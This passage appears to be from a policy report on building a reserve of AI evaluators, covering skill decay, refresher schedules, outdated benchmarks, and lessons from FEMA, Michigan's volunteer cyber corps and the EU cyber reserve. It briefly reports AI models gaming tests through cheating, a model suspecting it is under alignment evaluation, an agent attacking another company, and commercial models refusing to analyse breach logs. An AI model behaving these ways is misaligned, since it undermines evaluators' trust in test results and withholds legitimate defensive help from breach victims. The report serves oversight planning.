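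The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations to focus the money on people needed early and to determine how often skills needed refreshing. It also argued that, in all but the worst cases, mobilisation would be phased, leaving time to retrain many reservists. The recall a year later partly supported this, since the Army called a small, recently trained group and had time to give its infantrymen ten days of training. GAO had worried about a much larger call-up, of 115,000 people.

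### The policy of 2026

On March 23, 2026, the Pentagon issued new rules that describe the Individual Ready Reserve as "first and foremost" a "mobilization asset", according to Nieberg's *Pentagon calls Individual Ready Reserve a ‘mobilization asset’ in new policy* (2026). The services must include the reserve in their plans, particularly for full mobilisation. They will keep records of members' health, military qualifications and civilian skills, and each year they will screen members whose skills they might need in an emergency.

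Steve Minyard of the Reserve Organization of America, who used to advise the Pentagon office responsible for this policy, called the emphasis new. He said people used to wait out their contracts in the reserve, and the military did not much care what skills they had. But most of the day-to-day rules have changed little. Each service must plan refresher training and track who might need it, and the wording of these requirements closely follows rules dating back to at least 2013. Minyard also said the services lacked the money and staff to hold many in-person checks, so some members may only have to fill in a form about their address, job and health.

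The reserve has shrunk from nearly 450,000 soldiers in 1994 to 76,000 now, a figure Nieberg takes from a 2023 Army War College report. A smaller pool should be easier to keep track of, but it may not contain the right people. Minyard expected it to have few drone operators or cyber specialists, because those fields are new. It probably still has people who know how to pilot the landing craft that the Army Reserve got rid of a few years ago.

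## How fast unused skills fade, and which evaluation skills would

The Army's studies of former soldiers covered a handful of jobs. Psychologists have measured forgetting in hundreds of studies of other tasks, from golf putting to inserting breathing tubes, and have pooled the results in meta-analyses. These let us estimate roughly how often an evaluator reserve should hold refresher exercises. But most of the tasks were physical, and the people in the studies had mostly stopped using the skill, whereas a working evaluator uses some of the relevant skills every week.

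### Half the training gain in six and a half months

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Psychological Bulletin, 2025) is the largest of these meta-analyses. It draws on 457 reports and 1,344 effect sizes, each comparing performance at the end of training with performance later. It covers procedural skills with a motor component, which people show by doing something physical. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mixed speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06.

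A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose newly trained evaluators average 80 points on a practical test, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 70 and 90. A loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month would then be 0.8 points a month.

The losses add up, though. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which also draws on 457 sources and gives nearly the same results, estimates that accuracy falls by one standard deviation after 9 to 12 months. Someone who finished training in the middle of the group would by then perform at the level of its 16th percentile, and someone who finished at the 90th percentile would have dropped to the 61st.

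How much this matters depends on how much people gained from training. Tatel estimated the average gain at 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy and 1.89 for speed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* compares losses with these gains and estimates that people lose half of what they gained after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. An evaluator who still works quickly after half a year without practice may therefore be making more mistakes than their speed suggests.

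The figures for long gaps are uncertain. Of the 493 gaps between training and retesting in Tatel's main data, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy between studies, so two skills left unused for the same period can fade by very different amounts.

The estimate also has biases in both directions. In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons that Tatel collected, people did better on the later test. Many of these comparisons had very short gaps between tests, but in others people had probably practised in between or relearned the skill during the test, which would make the true loss larger than the estimate. But accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and a third of the accuracy results came from the laboratory, so a skill learned for a job may last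 somewhat longer than the average suggests.

### Does the loss grow steadily?

The best-known earlier meta-analysis, which Winfred Arthur and colleagues published in 1998, used 189 data points from 53 articles. It found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, but the averages Tatel reproduces from it do not rise steadily. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 after 29 to 90 days, and 1.27 after more than a year. Tatel gives the last figure as 1.40 elsewhere. Only three data points covered gaps of more than a year.

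The large loss in the first week may come from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only procedural skills and studies from the same period, the loss of accuracy within a week shrank to 0.13 standard deviations, while the loss after more than a year grew to 2.51.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covers only training relevant to organisations and uses 111 results from 35 manuscripts. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. It was 0.08 for gaps of less than a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer ones. There was no clear linear relationship between time and loss.

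This is less of a contradiction than it seems. None of the data covered gaps of more than 180 days, according to Tatel, and a gradual decline is hard to see over half a year when the studies differ in so many other ways. In a separate regression analysis, Wang also found that the length of disuse was one of the main predictors of loss. The safest reading is that skills do fade over months, but that anyone planning a reserve should not treat the monthly rate as precise.

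Wang's results on types of task may matter more to evaluators. People lost most on tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones, which roughly describes filling in an evidence form or remembering whom to phone. They lost only a modest amount on complex tasks. Tatel also found that complex skills lasted better, and suggested this was because people put more effort into learning them. If the same is true of evaluators, their judgement about whether a model has cheated may outlast their memory of the reserve's paperwork. Neither meta-analysis covers AI testing, so this is only a guess.

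### What is left between refreshers

The simplest forecast from a half-life of 6.5 months is an exponential curve, on which people lose half of their remaining training gain every 6.5 months and have 28% of the original gain left after 12 months. A straight line that also reaches the halfway point at 6.5 months leaves 8%. Tatel's own line drops at the start, then declines more gently, and leaves 20%.

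Incidents can happen at any time, so a reserve's planners need to know how much skill members would have on a random day. The table assumes that each refresher restores the full gain and that a call-up is equally likely at any time. The averages for Tatel's line are calculated from the published slope and starting point.

| Refresher interval | Average gain left (exponential) | Left just before the next refresher (exponential) | Average gain left (Tatel's line) | Left just before the next refresher (Tatel's line) |
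|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 56% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| 6 months | 74% | 53% | 68% | 52% |
| 3 months | 86% | 73% | 75% | 68% |

These are shares of what people gained in training, not of their total ability. Suppose an untrained person scores 40 out of 100 on a test of evidence handling and a newly trained one scores 90. On the exponential curve, members with yearly refreshers would average 68 over the year and fall to 54 by the day before the next refresher. With half-yearly refreshers, they would average 77 and fall to 66.

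An average score can hide long periods when members aren't ready. If the pass mark on this test were 70, members would fall below it a little less than five months after each exercise. In a reserve that met once a year, members would be unqualified for about seven months of the year, though their average score over the year would be only two points below the pass mark.

Each additional session also raises the average by less. Moving from yearly to half-yearly refreshers adds one session a year and raises it by 18 percentage points, while moving from half-yearly to quarterly adds two more and raises it by 12.

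Spreading out the same number of training days can help more than adding days. A South Korean reservist assigned to a wartime unit trains for three days in a row each year. If an evaluator reserve held its three days four months apart instead, members would keep an average of 81% of their training gain rather than 56%, assuming one day restores as much skill as three. The reserve would have to pay for three trips per member instead of one, unless members could take part remotely.

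Assuming that each refresher restores all lost skill is generous. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1976 Army study in which refresher training improved soldiers' performance on some tasks but not others. If each refresher restored only 80% of what members had lost, the exponential averages would fall to 48% for yearly sessions, 66% for half-yearly and 80% for quarterly.

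But the calculation ignores that refreshed skills may last longer than newly learned ones. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had occasional chances to use the skill, including in earlier retention tests. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is large compared with the average loss of 0.08.

Refreshers can also usually be shorter than the original course. According to a 1972 review that Gawron quotes, people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the trials they had first needed. The combat engineers at Fort Leonard Wood recovered a good deal in five days, but the weaker ones recovered much less.

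The one direct comparison of refresher intervals comes from hospital-style training. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between people who trained every three months and people who trained every six. Their estimated overall scores were about 96% and 95%, up from 86% at the start. The researchers suggested that training every six months may be enough. Chest compressions are a short physical task, and the trainees practised on a simulator that gave feedback, so evaluators should not expect scores that high from two sessions a year. Much longer gaps are risky even for resuscitation. In a study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

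### The skills that evaluators keep using

Working evaluators stay in practice through their jobs, so they risk losing far fewer of their skills than reserve soldiers do. The skills at risk are mostly those they need only for reserve duty.

| Skill | Does the day job keep it in use? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Yes | Obsolescence |
| Reading transcripts | Yes | Obsolescence |
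| Red-teaming | Yes, within the member's specialty | Obsolescence |
| Finding the relevant records in another developer's logs | Rarely | Both |
| Using the reserve's secure tools | No | Decay |
| Handling evidence | No | Decay |
| Following the chain of command | No | Decay |

Handling evidence sounds easy but is easy to get wrong. An evaluator who finds a suspicious transcript at work might open it, tidy it up and send it to a colleague. In an incident that may lead to a prosecution, they should first make an exact copy, leave the original alone and record who has had access to it. Experience does not help much here and may hurt, because the evaluator's everyday habits are wrong for such incidents.

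The chain of command can also change, so that members perfectly remember a version that is out of date. Accounts on secure systems expire too. A refresher therefore has to check that the reserve's phone numbers and passwords still work, as well as what its members remember.

For the skills at the top of the table, regular work is probably better than any refresher. Gawron describes a 1967 study of 176 military pilots, some of whom had flying duties while others flew only to stay proficient, much as a former evaluator might read a few transcripts every month. The second group had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing, and those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more did worse than those who had done so for less time.

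However, a day job keeps evaluators in practice only if it uses the skills the reserve needs. Someone who spends all year measuring how persuasive models are may be out of practice at finding software flaws, even though both are evaluation work.

AI tools may also make daily work less useful as practice. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of data from Carnegie Mellon's cybersecurity competitions. It argues that students can now get the right answer without building the skill, and reports a 43-point gap in improvement rates between students from before and after AI tools arrived. In 2026 the median time to solve a first hard challenge was five minutes.

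These were students learning a skill, so the data do not prove that professionals lose skills they already have. Still, evaluators increasingly rely on automated monitors to search transcripts, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. A person who only checks a monitor's summary gets little practice at noticing what the monitor missed. That practice would matter if the usual tools were unavailable, as they were for Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. Members should therefore have to read transcripts without AI help for at least part of each refresher, even if they use it for most of their paid work.

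### Ways to slow the loss

Trainers often recommend overlearning, which means continuing to practise in the same session after getting everything right once. It works well for a short time. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005) asked 130 students to learn which countries ten cities were in. Half went through the list five times and half 20 times. A week later, the students with more practice remembered 70% of the answers and the others 31%. After nine weeks the scores were 24% and 17%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

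In a second experiment, on the meanings of rare words, the benefit had disappeared after four weeks. Earlier studies made overlearning look better partly because they stopped too soon. Rohrer and colleagues point out that an earlier meta-analysis found a respectable benefit across 11 studies, none of which tested anyone after more than four weeks. A reserve that kept people drilling until late in the evening would see high test scores at the end of the exercise, but little of the benefit would remain by the next one.

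The reserve would do better to spread its practice out. *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practice* (2006) describes an experiment in which students practised ten mathematics problems, either all at once or in two sessions a week apart. The two groups did equally well a week after training, but after four weeks the students who had spread out their practice did far better.

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments and found that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the final test. *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008) put the best gap at about 5 to 10% of the delay for a test a year away. A new reservist who might not serve for a year should therefore have a second lesson 18 to 37 days after the first. The experiments in the 2006 review tested recall of words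 and facts, so they are more relevant to contact lists and reporting rules than to reading transcripts.

In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) studied a task closer to an evaluator's job. They trained 192 people to command a fleet in a naval warfare simulation, some over one week and others over two, then had them stop for eight weeks. When they came back, the two-week group had lost no skill, while the one-week group had declined.

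The advantage was limited. The two groups did equally well on a mission that neither had seen before, and they relearned the old ones at similar rates. Arthur and colleagues concluded that spacing is most worthwhile for people who must act immediately after a long break, without hands-on retraining. In an evaluator reserve, those people would be the few members who answer the first call.

The same experiment tested a refresher that required no practice. Some participants watched a ten-minute video each week that showed a bad decision, explained what was wrong with it and showed a better one. The videos made no measurable difference on the familiar mission, but people who watched them did 0.38 standard deviations better on the new one. Understanding why an action fails seems to help when the situation changes, and an AI incident is likely to be a new situation. Any old transcripts that members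 study at home should therefore come with an explanation of the mistakes.

Getting people to watch the videos is harder. Arthur and colleagues gave 76 participants optional online access to them and offered bonuses of $75 and $50 for the two best scores on the first mission after the break. Only 22 people watched any of the videos. They were more confident and more interested in mastering the task than the rest, but differed little in general mental ability. If an unpaid reserve relied on optional refresher training, the members who did it would probably be those who needed it least.

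For fixed procedures, it may be better to use written instructions than to rely on memory. In an Australian trial of simulated medical emergencies, *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance*, teams made 54% fewer errors when they had a handbook. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a study of simulated surgical crises in which teams missed 6% of lifesaving steps with checklists and 23% without them. Those teams left out steps under pressure even though they worked in medicine every day.

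A one-page checklist for evidence handling could therefore help more than an extra training day. The evaluator would not have to remember whether to copy a file before opening it. But the checklist would not help the evaluator work out why an agent had attacked another company, because whoever wrote it would not have known what the agent would do.

Members can also rehearse procedures on cheap equipment. Gawron describes a 1969 experiment in which 60 Army trainees learned to operate a missile launch panel using a working panel, one with no power or a reproduction. The three groups forgot roughly the same amount. A reserve could practise handling evidence with invented logs on an ordinary laptop, without waiting for a developer's permission. But members would need something much closer to the real system to learn where a particular company keeps its records.

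### When a test stops being useful

Knowledge can go out of date without being forgotten, and forgetting curves don't describe that loss. A member's knowledge of a test may be sound for months and then lose most of its value in a week when a new model comes out.

Until recently, many evaluators used SWE-bench Verified to measure how well models write software. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. An evaluator who last worked in January might run the test correctly but trust the score far too much.

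Tests can also become too easy. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A reservist whose yearly refresher fell in February would have had no training on ARC-AGI-3 while the top model score rose from under 1% to 100%.

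The models' behaviour during tests has changed too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, so an evaluator who learned the job on models that suspected this less often might trust the same transcript too much.

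A member who has forgotten how to preserve a log will probably look for the checklist. Outdated knowledge can be more dangerous than forgotten knowledge, because a member who trusts an obsolete test has no reason to look anything up.

Some evaluation skills should last much longer. One is the habit of asking how a model got its score before deciding what the score means. A good evaluator would ask this about the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, and METR faced the same kind of question with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. The habit does not depend on a particular test, so people who have been away from the work for a year may still have it, though they would need a briefing on current models to use it well.

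The reserve's managers could check their teaching material the way they check their members. Before each exercise, they could run its tests on the latest models and drop any test that every model passes or that the models seem to recognise.

### A schedule for refreshers

For the procedures that members use only when called up, two exercises a year look like a reasonable starting point. By the calculation, two are much better than one, and going to four adds less. But some procedures fade too quickly for even four exercises a year to maintain them. In a 1972 study of simulated spaceflight that Gawron quotes, people's control of the vehicle held up fairly well for three months, while their performance of fixed procedures had degraded strongly after one month. Checklists and a short drill between exercises would make up for some of that loss.

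Six months is too long to wait for news about models and tests. Monthly briefings would be more suitable, with an extra one whenever a widely used test fails or a new model behaves in an unfamiliar way. One possible schedule, with guesses for the hours, looks like this:

| Activity | How often | Time per member each year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise | Every six months | 2 days |
| Drill: sign in to the secure tools and handle a sample file | Midway between exercises | 2 hours |
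| Briefing on new models and tests, with transcripts to read | Monthly | 12 hours |

This comes to a little under four working days a year, about as much as an ordinary South Korean reservist's training but spread over the whole year. Members who test the newest models at work could skip most of the briefings, but everyone else would need all of them, along with regular practice at reading transcripts. The drills and briefings would have to be a condition of staying on the list, because few people watched the optional videos in the naval experiment.

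Each exercise should begin with a test. Tatel argues that only the first attempt after a break accurately measures what someone has retained, because people start relearning straight away. Testing first would also show managers which members they could send out that day.

In its first year, a reserve with 100 members could randomly assign them to return after three, six or twelve months and give them all the same test of procedures. The results could eventually replace the borrowed half-life of 6.5 months. If evaluators forget at the rate in the meta-analysis, the three groups would probably be large enough to distinguish three months from twelve, but not three from six. The reserve would have to accept that the twelve-month group might be poorly prepared if an incident came late in the year.

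## Civilian reserves for disasters and cyber-attacks

A reserve can train its members well and still have few of them turn up when it calls. Armies can order people to report, but civilian reserves mostly have to ask, and so would an evaluator reserve.

Three civilian systems have tried different ways of getting people to respond when called. The American disaster agency FEMA employs thousands of reservists and pays them mainly for the days they deploy. Michigan trains volunteers to help victims of cyber-attacks. The European Union pays cybersecurity companies to keep experts available.

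### A day to answer the call

FEMA's reservists hold two-year appointments and work only when a disaster requires them. According to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020), roughly 4,700 reservists were deployed at the peak of the 2017 disaster season, about 32% of the people FEMA had in the field. At the 2018 peak, there were roughly 4,500, or 44%. FEMA uses its reservists regularly, whereas Finland and South Korea keep theirs mainly for a possible war. In 2016 FEMA aimed to deploy each reservist at least once a year.

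Reservists must be ready to deploy at 24 hours' notice throughout their appointment, unless they have approved leave. Between deployments, FEMA pays them only for 40 hours of compulsory training and 32 hours of coordination with their cadre (their group of specialists), or at most nine working days a year.

Small teams of full-time FEMA staff are usually among the first to reach a disaster. When the managers there need more people, an automated system searches for a reservist with the right job title, giving priority to those who have gone longest without deploying. If that person refuses, the system asks the next one on the list. FEMA counts no answer within 24 hours as a refusal.

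Asking people one at a time can be slow when many refuse, as 48% did after Hurricane Maria in 2017. At that rate, FEMA would have to ask an average of 1.9 people to fill each post. If everyone who refused took the full 24 hours to reply, about one post in nine would still be empty after three days. Many people presumably reply sooner. An evaluator reserve could avoid the delay by asking all suitable members at once.

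No one knows how long FEMA's posts stayed empty, because managers often repeated unfilled requests and FEMA's system could not link a repeat to the original. For the same reason, the agency did not know how many requests it had met. An evaluator reserve would need better records to measure its response time.

### Who refused to go

GAO calculated how often FEMA staff turned down a deployment when the agency's records showed them as available:

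| Disaster | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Harvey (2017) | 30% |
| Hurricane Irma (2017) | 43% |
| Hurricane Maria (2017) | 48% |
| California wildfires (October 2017) | 42% |
| California wildfires (December 2017) | 18% |
| Hurricane Florence (2018) | 38% |
| Hurricane Michael (2018) | 42% |
| California wildfires (November 2018) | 40% |

These figures cover all of FEMA's disaster staff, including full-time employees, so the rate for reservists alone may have been different. FEMA officials blamed the high rate for Maria on harsh conditions in Puerto Rico and on fatigue from Harvey and Irma.

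In 1991, 85% of the former soldiers whom the US Army recalled reported for duty. The comparison favors the Army, which could legally require them to report and called most of them only once. But an evaluator reserve might also be called a second time soon after the first. OpenAI's September pause began 25 days after the company published its reports on the Hugging Face breach.

Reuters (2018) reported that about 500 FEMA reservists, or one in twelve, had ignored the agency's request to deploy in 2017. Paul Seldes, who had a background in field operations, was one of those who stopped answering. He had tried since 2011 to get an assignment that suited his background, but FEMA kept asking him to work in a call centre. A reserve of evaluators could lose people in the same way if it repeatedly asked specialists in software flaws to do routine transcript reading.

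Refusals are only part of the shortfall. When Hurricane Maria struck, 18 of FEMA's 23 cadres had at most a quarter of their staff available. If a cadre of 400 had 100 members available and 48% of them refused, 52 would go, or 13% of the cadre.

Most of the others were unavailable because they were already working on other disasters, so low availability partly reflects FEMA's use of its staff. FEMA still had only 17% of its disaster workforce available at the start of the 2024 hurricane season and 15% at the start of the 2025 season. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4% were available on November 1, 2024, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025).

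An evaluator reserve would probably be idle much more often than FEMA's, so most of its members should be free when the first incident occurs. FEMA's experience is more useful for predicting what would happen if a second incident followed within weeks.

### Qualified on paper

To qualify, a FEMA employee took courses and completed a book of tasks. A trained colleague, called a coach-and-evaluator, signed off each task after watching the employee do it, and managers reviewed the completed book.

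GAO held 14 discussion groups with disaster staff who used this system. In every group, people described colleagues who had officially qualified but could not do their jobs. Managers at one field office had 20 "qualified" staff who could not do basic tasks such as logging in to the programme's information system. Another group of managers there said about half of their qualified staff could not do their work proficiently. If the same were true of the cadre of 400 above, only about 26 of the 52 people who deployed could have done their work proficiently.

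GAO warns that its discussion groups do not represent the whole workforce, and the estimate of one half comes from a single office. But in 2016, investigators from FEMA's parent department heard similar complaints in five of the seven disaster deployments they examined.

At FEMA, both reservists and managers had reasons to want candidates to qualify before they were ready. Reservists got a pay rise when they qualified, and managers had targets for the share of staff who did. One supervisor admitted signing off a staff member on tasks she could not do well. FEMA later sent the staff member to a smaller disaster as the only person responsible for her area, and she could not do the job.

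The system also missed some of FEMA's most experienced full-time staff, who had never opened a task book because qualifying brought them no benefit. The best AI evaluators may be equally unwilling to fill in forms for a reserve they seldom think about. A short practical test would take less of their time, and outside examiners who do not know the candidates would have less reason to be generous.

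Reservists found it especially hard to improve their skills between disasters. Some could not easily take required online courses because they had no FEMA laptop. In June 2017 the cadre that helps individual survivors had one supervisor of record for every 807 reservists and other on-call staff. Even during the 2017 and 2018 disasters, 36% of the disaster workforce started a deployment without a coach-and-evaluator.

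Inexperience made this worse. Between June 2017 and May 2019 FEMA hired over 3,200 reservists, equal to 40% of the reserve at the end of that period. Experienced staff had to teach newcomers during the busiest days of a disaster. A reserve of evaluators that recruited heavily after its first big incident would have the same trouble during the next one.

### A reserve of people without other jobs

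Until 2022, FEMA reservists had no right to return to their regular jobs after a deployment. Current and former managers told Reuters that, as a result, most reservists were retirees or recent graduates who had not yet found steady work.

An evaluator reserve without job protection would tend to attract people whose skills were fading and lose those whose daily work kept their skills current.

FEMA also found that people leave when a reserve asks for more of their time. In 2012 it raised the number of days reservists had to deploy and moved many of them to positions with less responsibility. Officials told GAO that many reservists with years of experience and technical skills then left.

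FEMA pressed Congress for years to protect reservists' jobs, hoping to ease staff shortages and a recent wave of departures, according to Government Executive's *Deployed FEMA Responders Will Receive New Job Protections* (2022). In September 2022, Congress passed the *Civilian Reservist Emergency Workforce Act of 2021* (2022), usually called the CREW Act, which gave FEMA reservists the employment rights that military reservists already had. Employers must keep a reservist's job open and cannot penalise them or take away benefits because they deployed, according to FEMA's *Employment and Reemployment Protections for Reservists* (2024). The protection also covers critical training.

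It is hard to tell how much the act has helped. GAO's refusal rates all predate it. The reserve shrank from 7,869 people in October 2021 (according to a 2023 GAO report) to 6,674 in April 2026, but FEMA had stopped most hiring by then.

Similar protection would remove one obstacle for evaluators, but an AI company could still give a reservist's project to someone else during a two-month absence. In such a fast-moving field, losing the project might matter more to the reservist than the formal right to return.

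### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

FEMA's disaster workforce was well below strength before the latest cuts. It lost over 2,600 people, about 20% of its staff, in fiscal year 2020, and two years later it had 11,400 people against a target of 17,670. Officials partly blamed the pandemic, which kept staff busy all year and wore many of them out.

More than 4,300 employees of all kinds left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). Reservists did not qualify for the government's resignation offers, but a hiring freeze made it hard to replace those who left for other reasons. FEMA hired 4,275 people in fiscal year 2024 and only 134 between October 2025 and mid-May 2026, when the government partly lifted the freeze.

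Much deeper cuts nearly followed. FEMA's own offices recommended keeping about 23,000 staff, but in December 2025 the agency sent its parent department a plan for 11,383. GAO found no sign that the lower number was based on FEMA's workload. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a draft plan would cut the surge workforce, which deploys after major disasters, by 85%. International Business Times UK's *Leaked Emails Reveal FEMA Bracing for 11,500 Job Cuts* put that cut at nearly 6,500 posts and quoted a FEMA spokesperson denying that the agency was making percentage-based cuts.

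In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's plan to halve FEMA's workforce broke protections that Congress had given the agency after Hurricane Katrina (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). An evaluator reserve that existed only by ministerial order would have no comparable protection, and a new minister could let members' appointments expire.

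FEMA's backup, the Surge Capacity Force, also shrank. It lets FEMA borrow volunteers from other federal agencies when its own staff are too few. FEMA expected about 240 volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025, and the agencies that lend them had lost staff too.

Borrowing people also delays their normal work. The Environmental Protection Agency has 210 to 260 coordinators for oil and chemical spills. When it sent them to disasters, their ordinary cases piled up. An AI institute that lent out its evaluators would build up a similar backlog of untested models.

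### Michigan's volunteer hackers' fire brigade

Michigan's governor, Rick Snyder, proposed a volunteer cyber corps in 2013, with attacks on electric grids and transport networks in mind. The corps started in 2014 with 33 recruits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fighting cyberattacks with volunteers* (2017). People often compare it to a volunteer fire brigade.

Members of the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps, now called MiCyberCorps, keep their outside jobs. They need at least two years' experience in information security and a basic professional certificate, according to the State of Michigan's *MiCyberCorps*. They must also pass a background check and tests in networking, security, incident response and forensics. They commit to up to ten days of training and exercises a year and have to show that their employer supports them.

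In several ways this is the closest existing model for an evaluator reserve. Its members are civilian specialists who practise their skills at work, and the state tests them before they join. Ten days is more than twice the training working evaluators would need under the schedule suggested earlier.

Recruitment fell behind the state's hopes almost from the beginning:

| When | Members | Hoped for |
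|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2014 | 33 | 50 |
| March 2015 | About 30 | 75 |
| While legislators debated a bill on the corps | 52 | 200 by 2018 |
| July 2017 | 59 | |
| At the time of a critical audit | 99 | 120 within two months |

The 2015 figures come from StateTech's *Michigan Aims to Grow Volunteer Cyber Corps* (2015), and MIRS News reported the hope for 200. The original plan was for ten teams of five, one for each region of the state, according to an award entry published by NASCIO, an association of state technology officials. GCN (2022) gives 50 as the number of people first recruited, but that was probably the goal. In 2020 the state was still aiming for 200 members. The National Governors Association (2020) noted that the state was also considering organising teams by industry, because volunteers could do much of the work remotely.

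Michigan set aside $300,000 for the programme in 2017, or about $5,100 for each of its 59 members. That is very cheap for a well-trained specialist, provided someone eventually uses their skills.

Michigan went years without deploying its volunteer cyber corps. The state had not yet used the corps by 2017, despite frequent smaller attacks, according to a summary of the Pew article by SoS-VO, a website for security researchers. An undated article in Communications Today, written after Michigan passed its 2017 law on the corps, mentions deployments "which have yet to happen". The volunteers may have deployed since then, but the state's recruitment page gives no count.

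The corps may still have been worth having. Dan Lohrmann, a security executive, told Pew that it could give younger specialists practical experience and add to Michigan's cyber talent. But without deployments, the state could judge its volunteers only by their training. Officials conceded that they had not adequately evaluated whether the training worked, though volunteers often discussed it, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report*. The officials also agreed to vet volunteers more thoroughly.

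### Why a trained roster may go unused

In Michigan, part of the explanation was the rule for calling people up. As late as November 2017 the corps could respond only to a cyber emergency declared by the governor, its programme manager, Ray Davidson, told Interlochen Public Radio (2017). Davidson wanted to help with lesser incidents. (Communications Today dates the wider mandate to 2016, which is hard to reconcile with that interview.)

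Michigan had designed the corps for a catastrophe, but the state faced a steady stream of ordinary attacks. An AI reserve could easily repeat the mistake. If a government could call up evaluators only after declaring a national AI emergency, it would almost certainly not have called them up for the Hugging Face breach, which did not kill anyone or shut down essential services.

The Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017), in force since January 2018, lets volunteers help organisations with cybersecurity incidents. The affected organisation has to ask for help, and the state's technology department has to approve. Each volunteer also has to accept in writing and can refuse for any reason.

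Suppose 100 organisations in the state suffer serious attacks in a year. If ten ask for help and the department agrees in five cases, the corps has at most five deployments (the numbers are invented). Doubling its membership would not add any deployments, but persuading another ten victims to ask would double them if the department agreed at the same rate.

Victims have understandable reasons not to ask volunteers for help. A company with cyber insurance can call a response firm its insurer has already approved, and it may worry that using anyone else will lead to a dispute over its claim. That firm does the work every week, while the volunteers may never have worked together on a real attack. Some volunteers may also work for the victim's competitors, and a confidentiality agreement may not much reassure an executive about to show them the company's network.

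Liability is another difficulty. The act protects volunteers from certain claims for injury and property damage, since few people would volunteer if they could lose their house over a mistake. But if a volunteer accidentally wiped a hospital's records, the hospital might recover less money than it could from a commercial firm with a contract and insurance.

Nobody has shown how much each of these reasons mattered in Michigan. Victims certainly need help in some months. In October 2026, when response firms were turning victims away, a free team of volunteers would have looked much more attractive, provided the volunteers' own employers did not need them at the same time.

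AI developers would have even stronger reasons not to ask. After the July breach, OpenAI chose its own evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, and could agree with them on secrecy and publication. A developer in the same position would be unlikely to ask a government to choose them instead. A reserve that deployed only at a developer's request might therefore wait as long as Michigan's did. It would be used more if other victims or a regulator could also request it.

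Reserve members can also be given work between emergencies. Volunteer units in Michigan, Wisconsin and Ohio assess the security of government systems as well as respond to incidents, according to GCN's account of a report by the National Governors Association (2022). An organisation that has already let volunteers check its defences knows whom to call, and the volunteers know something about its systems. Evaluators could check the AI systems that hospitals and power companies use. This would be easier to arrange than practice on a developer's unreleased models, and it would prepare evaluators for incidents like the one in the power-grid scenario.

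### Europe pays companies to be ready

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of security companies rather than individual members. The companies agree in advance to help with major incidents. The reserve's legal basis is the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025. That August, the European Commission put ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in charge of the reserve and gave it €36 million to hire the companies (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025).

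The €36 million covers three years, an average of €12 million a year. That is a lot for ENISA, whose entire 2025 budget was €26.9 million (GIT Sicherheit, 2025), but little when divided among the 27 member states. At an invented price of €1,500 per expert per day, it would buy 24,000 days if ENISA spent it on nothing else. An equal share for each state would be just under 300 days a year, or little more than one full-time expert.

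Dividing a shared reserve equally among countries would defeat its purpose. Most countries will not have a major incident in the same month, so one that does can use far more than its share. The same would apply to evaluators, perhaps more strongly, since a small country might need a specialist in AI backdoors only once in several years.

A separate, much smaller budget line covers reserve services for EU institutions. ENISA invited companies to bid for up to €1.2 million of these services over three years. At the same invented price, €400,000 a year would pay for ten experts for a little over five working weeks each year.

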